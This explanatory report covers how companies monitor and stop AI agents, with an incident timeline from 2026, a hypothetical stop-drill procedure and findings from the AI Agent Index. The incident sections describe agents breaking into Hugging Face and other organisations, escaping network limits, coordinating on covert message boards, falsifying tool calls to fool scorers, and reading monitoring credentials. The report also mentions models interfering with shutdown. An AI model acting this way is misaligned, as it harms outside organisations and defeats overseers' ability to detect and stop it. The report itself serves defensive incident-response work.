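Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, or may give the agent harder tasks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code required manual approval by default at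 the time. Some of the increase may therefore reflect users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Now that auto mode is the default, new users probably start with far more automatic approval than the 20% in the study.

Users interrupt Claude for several reasons, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. Most commonly, in 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The Decoder's list of reasons has no separate category for preventing harm.

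On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. Most of its questions were about the work, such as which approach the user preferred, and only 11% were requests for approval before an action. Among agents built on Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones.

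### Automatic stops and human ones

A program can respond to an alert in under a second, while OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to do so. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute can make at most one more call before the program responds, but 600 in 30 minutes. However, when the program is wrong, it interrupts useful work just as quickly.

OpenAI's automatic stop for customers relies on an after-the-fact monitor, described in its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, so a harmful action may already be complete when the alert comes. OpenAI can then refuse further requests in that conversation, but the customer's own software still has to stop carrying out actions it has already received. OpenAI also tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. An alert marked `request_paused` confirms only that OpenAI has registered the block, not that the agent has stopped.

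Whether OpenAI can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. With OpenAI's Responses interface, the monitor can stop a conversation if the software preserves the conversation's context in one of three ways that let OpenAI recognise later requests as a continuation. Otherwise, the customer can receive alerts but the conversation continues. The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface. Alerts and automatic stopping are separate, so a customer who has set up alerts may not have automatic stopping.

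False alarms also do more harm in some products than in others. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but OpenAI offers developers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. Suppose each of the ten false alerts a day in the earlier example halts an agent. The company loses a little over three hours of agent work a day if a person can resume each agent after 20 minutes, but 40 hours if each stop destroys four hours of work. It is therefore often best to pause the agent automatically and have a person decide whether to resume it.

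OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, even ones that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. It also made the first monitor for its long-running internal model deliberately conservative, and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. Such adjustments matter for safety as well as convenience, because Check Point warns that users may try to get around controls that interrupt them too readily.

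Some companies leave the decision entirely to people. Okta, which sells login-management software, says policy violations and unusual behaviour don't trigger its kill switch. To prevent the agent from getting new tokens, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. This prevents false alarms from stopping an agent automatically, but the agent keeps its access while someone notices the alert and works through the three steps. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* instead treats a manual button as a last resort for faults that automated responses have missed.

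OpenAI told Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply, written that day, dates it to 31 August. OpenAI also said that it would monitor its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. It did not provide the attack logs Casar had requested.

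The Next Web reports that OpenAI eventually aims to have a tiered system, with fully automatic shutdown for severe issues. Limiting automatic shutdown to severe issues makes sense because false alarms stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. A monitor that raises 56 false alarms for every correct one could still be worth acting on if it might prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not if it only prevents an occasional badly edited file.

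## How long it took to notice agents that went wrong in 2026

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI took more than eight days to notice it, and by then the attack had been over for almost six days.

The table shows separately when the first unauthorised action happened, when it was detected, when it was stopped and when those affected were told, because a company can be quick at one step and slow at another. Clock times are in UTC.

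| Incident | First unauthorised action | Detection | Stop | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an OpenAI package server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | None needed; the server was OpenAI's own |
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face handled it | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | Public disclosure on 16 July |
| Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI handled it | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | Began on 19 July, 17:37 | 20 July |
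| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unknown | 10 September |
| Anthropic's test incidents | April, for the earliest tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | By 25 September | Unknown |

The delays depend on which action counts as the first. An OpenAI agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May, 67 days before the alert of 19 July, and agents regained forbidden internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert. The table counts from when confidential data first leaked from Hugging Face's own servers, which gives OpenAI the shortest delay of the three.

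### An alert on 27 June and a stop on 5 July

According to OpenAI, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload a file it needed. The server supplied software packages to agents in many separate sandboxes, and those agents shared a credential, so they could read each other's notes. Within weeks they were using the server as a message board.

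On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator access to the server. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents kept their access and eventually overloaded the server, which OpenAI took offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert.

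The on-call responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July alert still didn't know about it. The security staff had lost track of a warning that some of them had already investigated. A shared list of earlier alerts about the same server might have helped more than a better monitor. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a post published the same day that they "should have".

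### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later examined the agents' traces at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks.

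On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to a new message board. At 04:38 the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential settings from a Hugging Face server. Working credentials for Hugging Face's live systems were on the board 26 minutes later. By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

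About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These counts are approximate. The three researchers had six days on site, far too little time to read about 1,300 very long traces, so they had AI agents do most of the reading and sometimes took a while to catch those agents' mistakes. They estimate that the traces contain a little over 90% of the studied agents' activity on the board.

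#### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or combined them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the consultancy noze's summary of the company's own account. An alarm triggered only by visible damage would also have had little to detect. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

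Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts eventually connected the signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, so the attack was probably detected that Monday. The attack had run through the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

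The defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 took place on the Saturday, 3,892 on the Sunday and 1,130 on the Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of Sunday, but they don't know why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack when it cut off access.

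Working out what the agents had touched was also slow, because Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial AI models whose safety filters blocked real attack commands. It then used a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the review concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

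#### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, using a model the company couldn't identify. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual account activity around OpenAI's package server. By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that day.

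OpenAI came across evidence of the attack on Hugging Face only while investigating a later attack on itself. Without that second attack, the connection might have depended on Hugging Face recognising the server name.

The stop on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets, which they read at 14:43, included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff paged about a breach this serious would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33 unless they could rule out the breach.

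After the tests were stopped, responders still had to clean up what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six pods that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had set up. Leftovers like these had already caused harm on 19 July, when agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

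### Which monitors were running

OpenAI confirms that its monitors for reading models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had also turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the most its models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and auto-review that its customers get.

Conventional security tools, which watch network traffic and account activity for signs of an intruder, produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. But responders couldn't tell from these tools what the agents were trying to do.

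According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised. But for its review of the incident, OpenAI tuned the monitors to find the kinds of behaviour that had already occurred, and an unfamiliar problem may be harder to catch. The METR and Redwood researchers did not assess the safeguards, so their report does not independently verify the claim. A page would also have helped only if the staff had responded differently from their colleagues on 27 June.

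Falsified tool calls are a good reason to read agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Wijk and colleagues found them in at least 96 of the traces, apparently as small tests of whether the agents could fool the scorer. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may concern different records, but a monitor that relied only on the falsified tool calls could have missed what an agent did.

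### Medicare, Anthropic's tests and the September training run

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Detection took 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August, and telling the government took another 10 to 40. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day that it found the link, so it can give notice quickly. The delay in telling Australia matters because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its credentials or check what else happened.

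Anthropic's incidents also came out late. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two named Claude models and an internal one got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed this publicly on 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the earliest incident, though it may have told the three organisations sooner. In one case, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

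On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September. This five-day delay is much shorter than the others, possibly because of the monitoring OpenAI added in August, although a single forbidden connection is also simpler to investigate than a break-in by 700 agents.

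### Why the cases give no rate for ordinary use

Nobody knows how many similar incidents companies missed. The known ones came to light because a victim investigated, a security tool raised an alert or a developer went back through its records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests that the attack prompted developers to search old tests. If so, the reports cluster in July and August partly because that is when developers searched.

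After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded them for it. These signs existed before the attack, but OpenAI hadn't looked for them on this scale.

The delays in the table are also biased, in a direction that is hard to determine. The table leaves out incidents that nobody ever noticed, which would have the longest delays. It may also leave out incidents that a monitor stopped within minutes, because companies have little reason to publish them.

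The Hugging Face case allows a rough calculation of the share of agents involved in one test. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. But these agents had unusually large reasoning allowances, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent asked to fix a failing test faces few of the same pressures.

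Safeguards differ too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and standing instructions from its products. This is OpenAI's own result for one test, but it gives good reason not to apply the July figures to customers. The risk still isn't negligible for a company running very large numbers of agents. A single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours.

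### What the companies halted, and what they required before restarting

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after the first block, staff found one remaining version in use and shut it down, even though OpenAI had full control of its own machines throughout.

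OpenAI's conditions for restarting depended on the type of work. Each workload needed a restricted environment, limits on network access, suitable instructions for the model, monitoring and a review. Code from high-risk tests had to run in isolated virtual machines with no direct or indirect route to the internet. OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and didn't automatically allow less risky cybersecurity tests to resume.

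In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the new safeguards. *Path to Astra* says the large run started on 28 August. OpenAI had said it first wanted "more evidence of alignment", a reasonable but loose condition, since it names no score or test that a model has to pass. OpenAI also decides for itself whether to go ahead, with its own safety committees reviewing the work.

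Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The incident of 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI started its large run, so the network restrictions it had tightened over the summer still had at least one gap. This time, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead connects the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

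## Testing the stop and writing the procedure down

On 29 July, four days after OpenAI had ordered an end to all use of its research model, staff found a version still running. A company can use a drill to check for versions that keep running after a stop order, before it has to stop an agent in an emergency.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire describes a test called a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The article, which names no author or original publisher, argues that organisations should give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop. It also argues that the drill must cover agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several do together.

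A drill can't test whether an agent's access is revoked unless the agent has some, so the first drills need test credentials and copies of live systems. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests a version for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including an unsent supplier notification and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard isn't enough evidence that the stop worked.

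In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) also recommends an independent check, based on records that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change. Checking whether a process is still running is often easier than judging an agent's work, because it doesn't require understanding the task.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, so the stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. A drill should send the stop command to the harness, the operating system and the systems that issue credentials, rather than into the chat.

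### A drill at a company with 40 agents

Suppose a software company called Larkfield runs 40 coding agents in the cloud. A tester who won't take part in the stop gives them ordinary coding tasks on a copy of the company's systems. The tester also plants four harmless items the stop might miss: a script that contacts a test server every five seconds, a task waiting in the queue, a subagent, and a scheduled job that will run once, 11 minutes after the stop order. The job uses its own key, which isn't on the company's list of agent credentials.

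Before the drill, Larkfield writes down what counts as a pass. Otherwise, staff might decide afterwards that one late job doesn't matter.

| Measure | How the tester measures it | Pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the stop order to the last action in the logs of the systems that the agents use | At most two minutes for every agent | 11 minutes because of the scheduled job; 45 seconds without it |
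| Residual activity | Search for processes, queued tasks and schedules, then watch for 25 hours | Nothing continues | The scheduled job ran |
| Relaunch | Count new agent sessions and containers over the same 25 hours | None | None |
| Remaining credentials | Try each credential from a separate machine | Every system refuses | Systems refused all 80 on the list but accepted the job's key |
| Damage to unfinished work | Open each project, run its tests and compare it with the last saved version | No damaged databases, and at most an hour of lost work per agent | Two half-finished edits; at most 40 minutes lost |

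The tester watches for 25 hours because some of Larkfield's jobs run once a day, and a shorter watch could miss one.

Larkfield fails three of the five measures because of a single job. The responders missed it because they worked from the company's list of credentials and tasks, and a check based on the same list would have missed it too. The system that the job contacted kept its own log, which let the tester confirm that the job had run.

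The time limit applies to every agent because an average can hide a serious failure, as *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military AI in Eurasia Review, points out. If 29 agents take 20 seconds each to stop and one takes 40 minutes, the average is about 99 seconds, which would meet a two-minute limit. The article also calls control "unverified" when evidence is missing, so if the logs have a gap, the tester should repeat the drill rather than record a pass.

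The limit should depend on what the agents could do in that time, and it has to be achievable. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of a train, where no rule can make the stopping time shorter than the physics of braking allows. If one of Larkfield's systems accepts a revoked credential for an hour, then to meet a two-minute limit the company has to change that system or block access to it.

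A drill that begins with the stop order also leaves out the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Larkfield should start some drills, including some at weekends, with an unannounced alert. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within an hour on a Saturday. For comparison, Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

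### Changing the moment, the number of agents and the network

A stop may work while an agent is waiting for the model but fail while it is changing a database. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how agents respond to shutdown requests by inserting one at a chosen point in a recorded conversation, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Larkfield could use the same scale to spread its drills across a task, for example at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But the scale measures progress through the conversation, not elapsed time or completed work, so a command that runs for an hour may take up only a tiny part of it. Larkfield should therefore also run drills during specific events, such as a long command, a database migration or the launch of a subagent.

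Stopping one of Larkfield's 40 agents shows whether the other 39 can keep working. Stopping ten that share a task shows whether any of the remaining agents replaces them or takes over their work. Stopping all 40 shows whether the shutdown script can handle that many at once.

To test the stop order when a connection is lost, the tester disconnects a machine before giving the order. The order can't reach the machine, so commands already running there may continue. A harness can guard against this by requiring new permission from a central server every minute and ending the agent and its programs if none arrives. After ten minutes, the tester reconnects the machine and checks whether anything resumes.

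Stopping an agent can also set off new activity. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Responders have to disable that task before they stop the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

Three moments, three group sizes and two network conditions make 18 combinations to drill. These drills test known conditions, but people looking for a way round the controls may find conditions the drills miss. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from three US government agencies, recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before an organisation starts using them. It advises using AI systems for this only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

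### What a clean record proves

Suppose Larkfield fixes the fault and then completes 30 drills without a failure. If the stop fails with probability *p* in each drill, and the drills are independent, the probability of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

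For 30 drills, *p* is about 9.5%, which means a stop that fails that often would still pass all 30 drills 5% of the time.

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 drills, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. These figures are upper limits, so the real failure rate may be much lower. With one failure in 30 drills, the limit rises to about 15%.

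After a repair, Larkfield has to restart its count of drills, because the earlier ones tested a different system. Eurasia Review recommends a new assessment whenever an organisation changes the model, adds a tool, expands a permission or alters how agents delegate work. A company that updates its agents every month will therefore struggle to reach 300 full drills on one version. It can automate single-agent drills, though, and 300 of those spread across 40 agents is only seven or eight each.

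The calculation is also misleading if the drills resemble one another. Suppose the stop always fails during a database migration, and Larkfield's agents spend 5% of their working time on migrations. If the company runs all 300 drills while agents are fixing tests, every drill passes. The formula then gives an upper limit of 1%, although the real failure rate is 5%. If Larkfield instead ran the drills at random moments during the agents' work, 30 drills would still miss the fault about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), but 300 would almost certainly find it.

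Stopping 40 agents with one switch counts as closer to one drill than to 40, because a broken switch affects all of them. A standard statistical correction divides the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of stops in each batch and *r* is the correlation between results in the same batch. Suppose Larkfield makes 300 stops in ten batches of 30, with a correlation of 0.5. The results are then equivalent to about 19 independent drills (300 ÷ 15.5), and the upper limit is roughly 14% instead of 1%.

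Larkfield needs both random and deliberately difficult drills. Random drills let it estimate how often the stop fails in ordinary work. Difficult ones, such as a stop in the middle of a migration, reveal faults sooner but don't give that rate, because the tester chose them for their difficulty. Neither kind rules out a fault in something the tester never checked, and Larkfield might complete 300 drills without trying a key that nobody had listed.

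### A written procedure

Larkfield's responders should use the same written procedure in drills and in emergencies, so that drills also reveal missing steps and outdated phone numbers. The middle column of this short version contains lines the company could publish without helping an attacker. The time limits are examples, and the law may require faster notice.

| Part | Line that Larkfield could publish | Detail to keep confidential |
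|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of platform engineering owns this procedure. The engineer on call may stop one agent or all 40 without asking first. | Names, phone numbers and the accounts that can give the order |
| Triggers for a stop | An agent uses a credential that isn't its own, sends company data to an unapproved address or changes live customer data without approval. | Exact detection rules and thresholds |
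| Triggers for a pause | A monitor fails, or staff can't quickly establish that an alert is false. If nobody responds, a timer pauses the agents concerned. | The timer's length, currently ten minutes, and any activity that the monitors don't cover |
| Order of actions | Revoke credentials and prevent their renewal; block outgoing connections; cut off inference and suspend queues; save evidence; shut down what remains and search for leftovers. | The scripts, their locations and any system that they can't reach |
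| Evidence to keep | Agents' traces, logs from the systems they used, and copies of affected machines' disks and memory. Larkfield keeps the logs for 12 months. | Storage locations and who has access |
| People to notify | The security lead immediately, affected teams within an hour, and affected customers and outside organisations within 24 hours. | The contact list and details of open investigations |
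| Conditions for restarting | Staff know the cause and have fixed it, an independent check finds nothing still running, the monitors and the stop work, and the chief technology officer approves. | Weaknesses that staff haven't fixed yet |
| Last full drill | 21 November 2026, with all 40 agents: passed. The drill on 14 November failed. | How to reproduce any fault that remains |

An attacker could learn from the details in the last column whom to impersonate, how to avoid setting off an alarm, or how much time remains before the agents pause. The general order of actions reveals much less, since cloud providers already document most of the controls involved.

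The timer only pauses agents, in line with the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which recommends that automated responses be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible".

For a wider stop, the engineer on call also needs to know which services depend on the agents. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what a company can isolate without breaking its live services, and the consequences of doing nothing. Larkfield might find that 35 agents only write code for later review, while five help run a customer service. The engineer could then pause the 35 immediately and transfer the other five agents' work to staff.

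Revoking credentials is the first action, so Larkfield needs to know how long it takes. The SANS Institute suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper".

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of what it did as a claim rather than evidence. It also describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, which Anthropic said went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none from the day of the tip by the time it was discovered, which shows why Larkfield keeps logs for a year.

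Outsiders may notice a problem before Larkfield does, as Hugging Face did in July, so the company should also publish an address where they can report it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up such a channel for affected organisations.

Larkfield's restart conditions are close to the agencies' advice. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm before a restart that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that work should resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. Lu recommends reviewing any saved state the agents will reuse. At Larkfield, that review should include saved instructions and schedules, because either could restart the work the company had just stopped.

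## What developers publish about stopping and monitoring, and why it is often so little

Larkfield, the invented company in the stop drill, could publish part of its stop procedure without helping an attacker. Most real developers publish much less. The main evidence for this comes from the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and other universities have compiled it twice, covering agents as of the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

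### What the two editions counted

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 systems, each on a card with 33 fields. The field on monitoring and shutdown records whether there are "any notable methods or protocols" for shutting the system down if it behaves harmfully. The paper gives no total for this field, although the cards are public, according to the *Further Details* page of the index's 2024 edition.

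The paper does give totals for related disclosures. Of the 67 systems, 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code, but only 13 had a published safety policy. Developers had reported internal safety tests for five systems and external ones for six.

A total for the shutdown field would be hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they found no information, so such an entry could mean that a system had no shutdown procedure or that its developer hadn't described one. People could also interpret "notable" differently, so one person might list an ordinary stop button that another would leave out.

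For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer agents in more detail, with 45 fields for each of 30 agents.

| Finding in the 2025 edition | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented stop, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx, n8n) |
| Detailed trace of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
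| Summarised reasoning, without a detailed trace | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about tests by outsiders | 23 |

The first two rows don't account for six of the agents, and the paper doesn't say how it classified them. It does say that some enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents that automate business tasks, let a customer stop all agents or withdraw the deployment, but not stop just one agent.

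The usage field covers activity and consumption, so the 12 agents in that row may still have a safety monitor. Claude Code's entry, for example, mentions only that the user can see how much context, the text the model is working with, is in use. None of the 45 fields is specifically about monitors that developers run themselves, like the one OpenAI uses to check customers' agents, though a few entries mention such monitoring under guardrails.

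The paper's headline finding, that 135 of 240 safety fields are empty, doesn't measure what developers publish about stopping agents, because stop controls and traces belong to a separate group of fields about autonomy. The eight safety fields for each agent cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal tests, outside tests, benchmark results, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

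Developers publish less about safety than about other subjects. About 56% of the safety fields are empty, compared with about 8% of all the others (92 of 1,110). Some empty safety fields are good news, because the incident field can read "None found" for a product with no known incidents, as it does for Codex and Gemini CLI. But even if the incident field is counted as empty for all 22 agents without a listed incident, excluding it lowers the share only from 56% to 54%.

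The two editions of the AI Agent Index can't show whether disclosure improved during 2025. The second has stricter entry requirements and, according to its *Further Details* page, shares only nine fields with the first.

### Undocumented and absent

An agent may have a stop option that its developer hasn't documented. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information about something and "None" when they had confirmed that it didn't exist. People who repeat the findings can easily lose this distinction and turn "no documented stop option" into "no stop option".

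The researchers relied on websites, manuals, demonstrations, published papers and, where possible, the product's own screens. They didn't test how the agents behaved. For open-source agents, they read the documentation rather than the code, so they could have missed a stop command that the developer had written but never documented.

Alibaba's Mobile-Agent shows that an agent may be stoppable even when no stop option is listed for it. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, the interface doesn't seem to have a way to stop the agent once it is running, but much of the entry's information about control comes from a demonstration video. Under sandboxing, the same entry cites Alibaba's documentation for a related phone-control service, which includes a command called `kill_sandbox`. Judging by its name, this command shuts down the environment the agent works in, so the agent could do nothing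 more there even if its model kept producing text. Mobile-Agent is also open source, so anyone running it on their own computer can end its processes through the operating system.

HubSpot's case is less clear. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an undated assessment by a security company, describes HubSpot's agents as running in the background "without a per-instance stop mechanism", so a customer can't stop just one running copy. This goes further than the Index, which reports only that no stop is documented. The assessment may not be independent evidence, because its wording is close to the Index's and Adversa may have used the Index as a source. A HubSpot customer could check in a few minutes by starting a harmless agent and trying to stop it.

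The entries for all four agents describe what was public on 31 December 2025, and any of the companies may have documented a way to stop its agent since then.

On 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entry and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% of the companies responded, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. The response rate for the first edition was 36%, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic groups in that edition, who often replied. The comment period also included the Christmas and New Year holidays. A company that didn't reply may never have read its entry, so its silence doesn't confirm that the entry is right.

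The choice of agents limits the findings too. An agent had to have many searches, a popular code project, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several industry commitments or indexes. It also had to be useful for general tasks, so Staufer and colleagues excluded products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Cursor and Devin, two other well-known coding agents, were among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. The Index is therefore better evidence about prominent general-purpose agents than about the tools that many programmers use every day.

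### Three coding agents and the rest

The 2025 edition includes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that programmers run from a terminal. The table compares their entries with Mobile-Agent's. It is based on the sample entry in Staufer and colleagues' paper and the AI Agent Index's *Codex* and *Gemini CLI* entries.

| Field | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Mobile-Agent |
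|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | User can pause or stop at any time | User can pause or stop at any time | User can pause or stop at any time | No option visible in the interface |
| What the user can see | Summarised reasoning and a to-do list | Summarised reasoning, with a more detailed transcript available | Summarised reasoning and the current task | Reasoning and a record of every action |
| User approval | Commands, edits and reading outside the starting folder | Every edit and command at first; fewer once the user trusts the folder | Commands and edits | None found |
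| Outside safety tests | A test of resistance to attacks | Tests of hacking ability by the security company Irregular | None found | None found |
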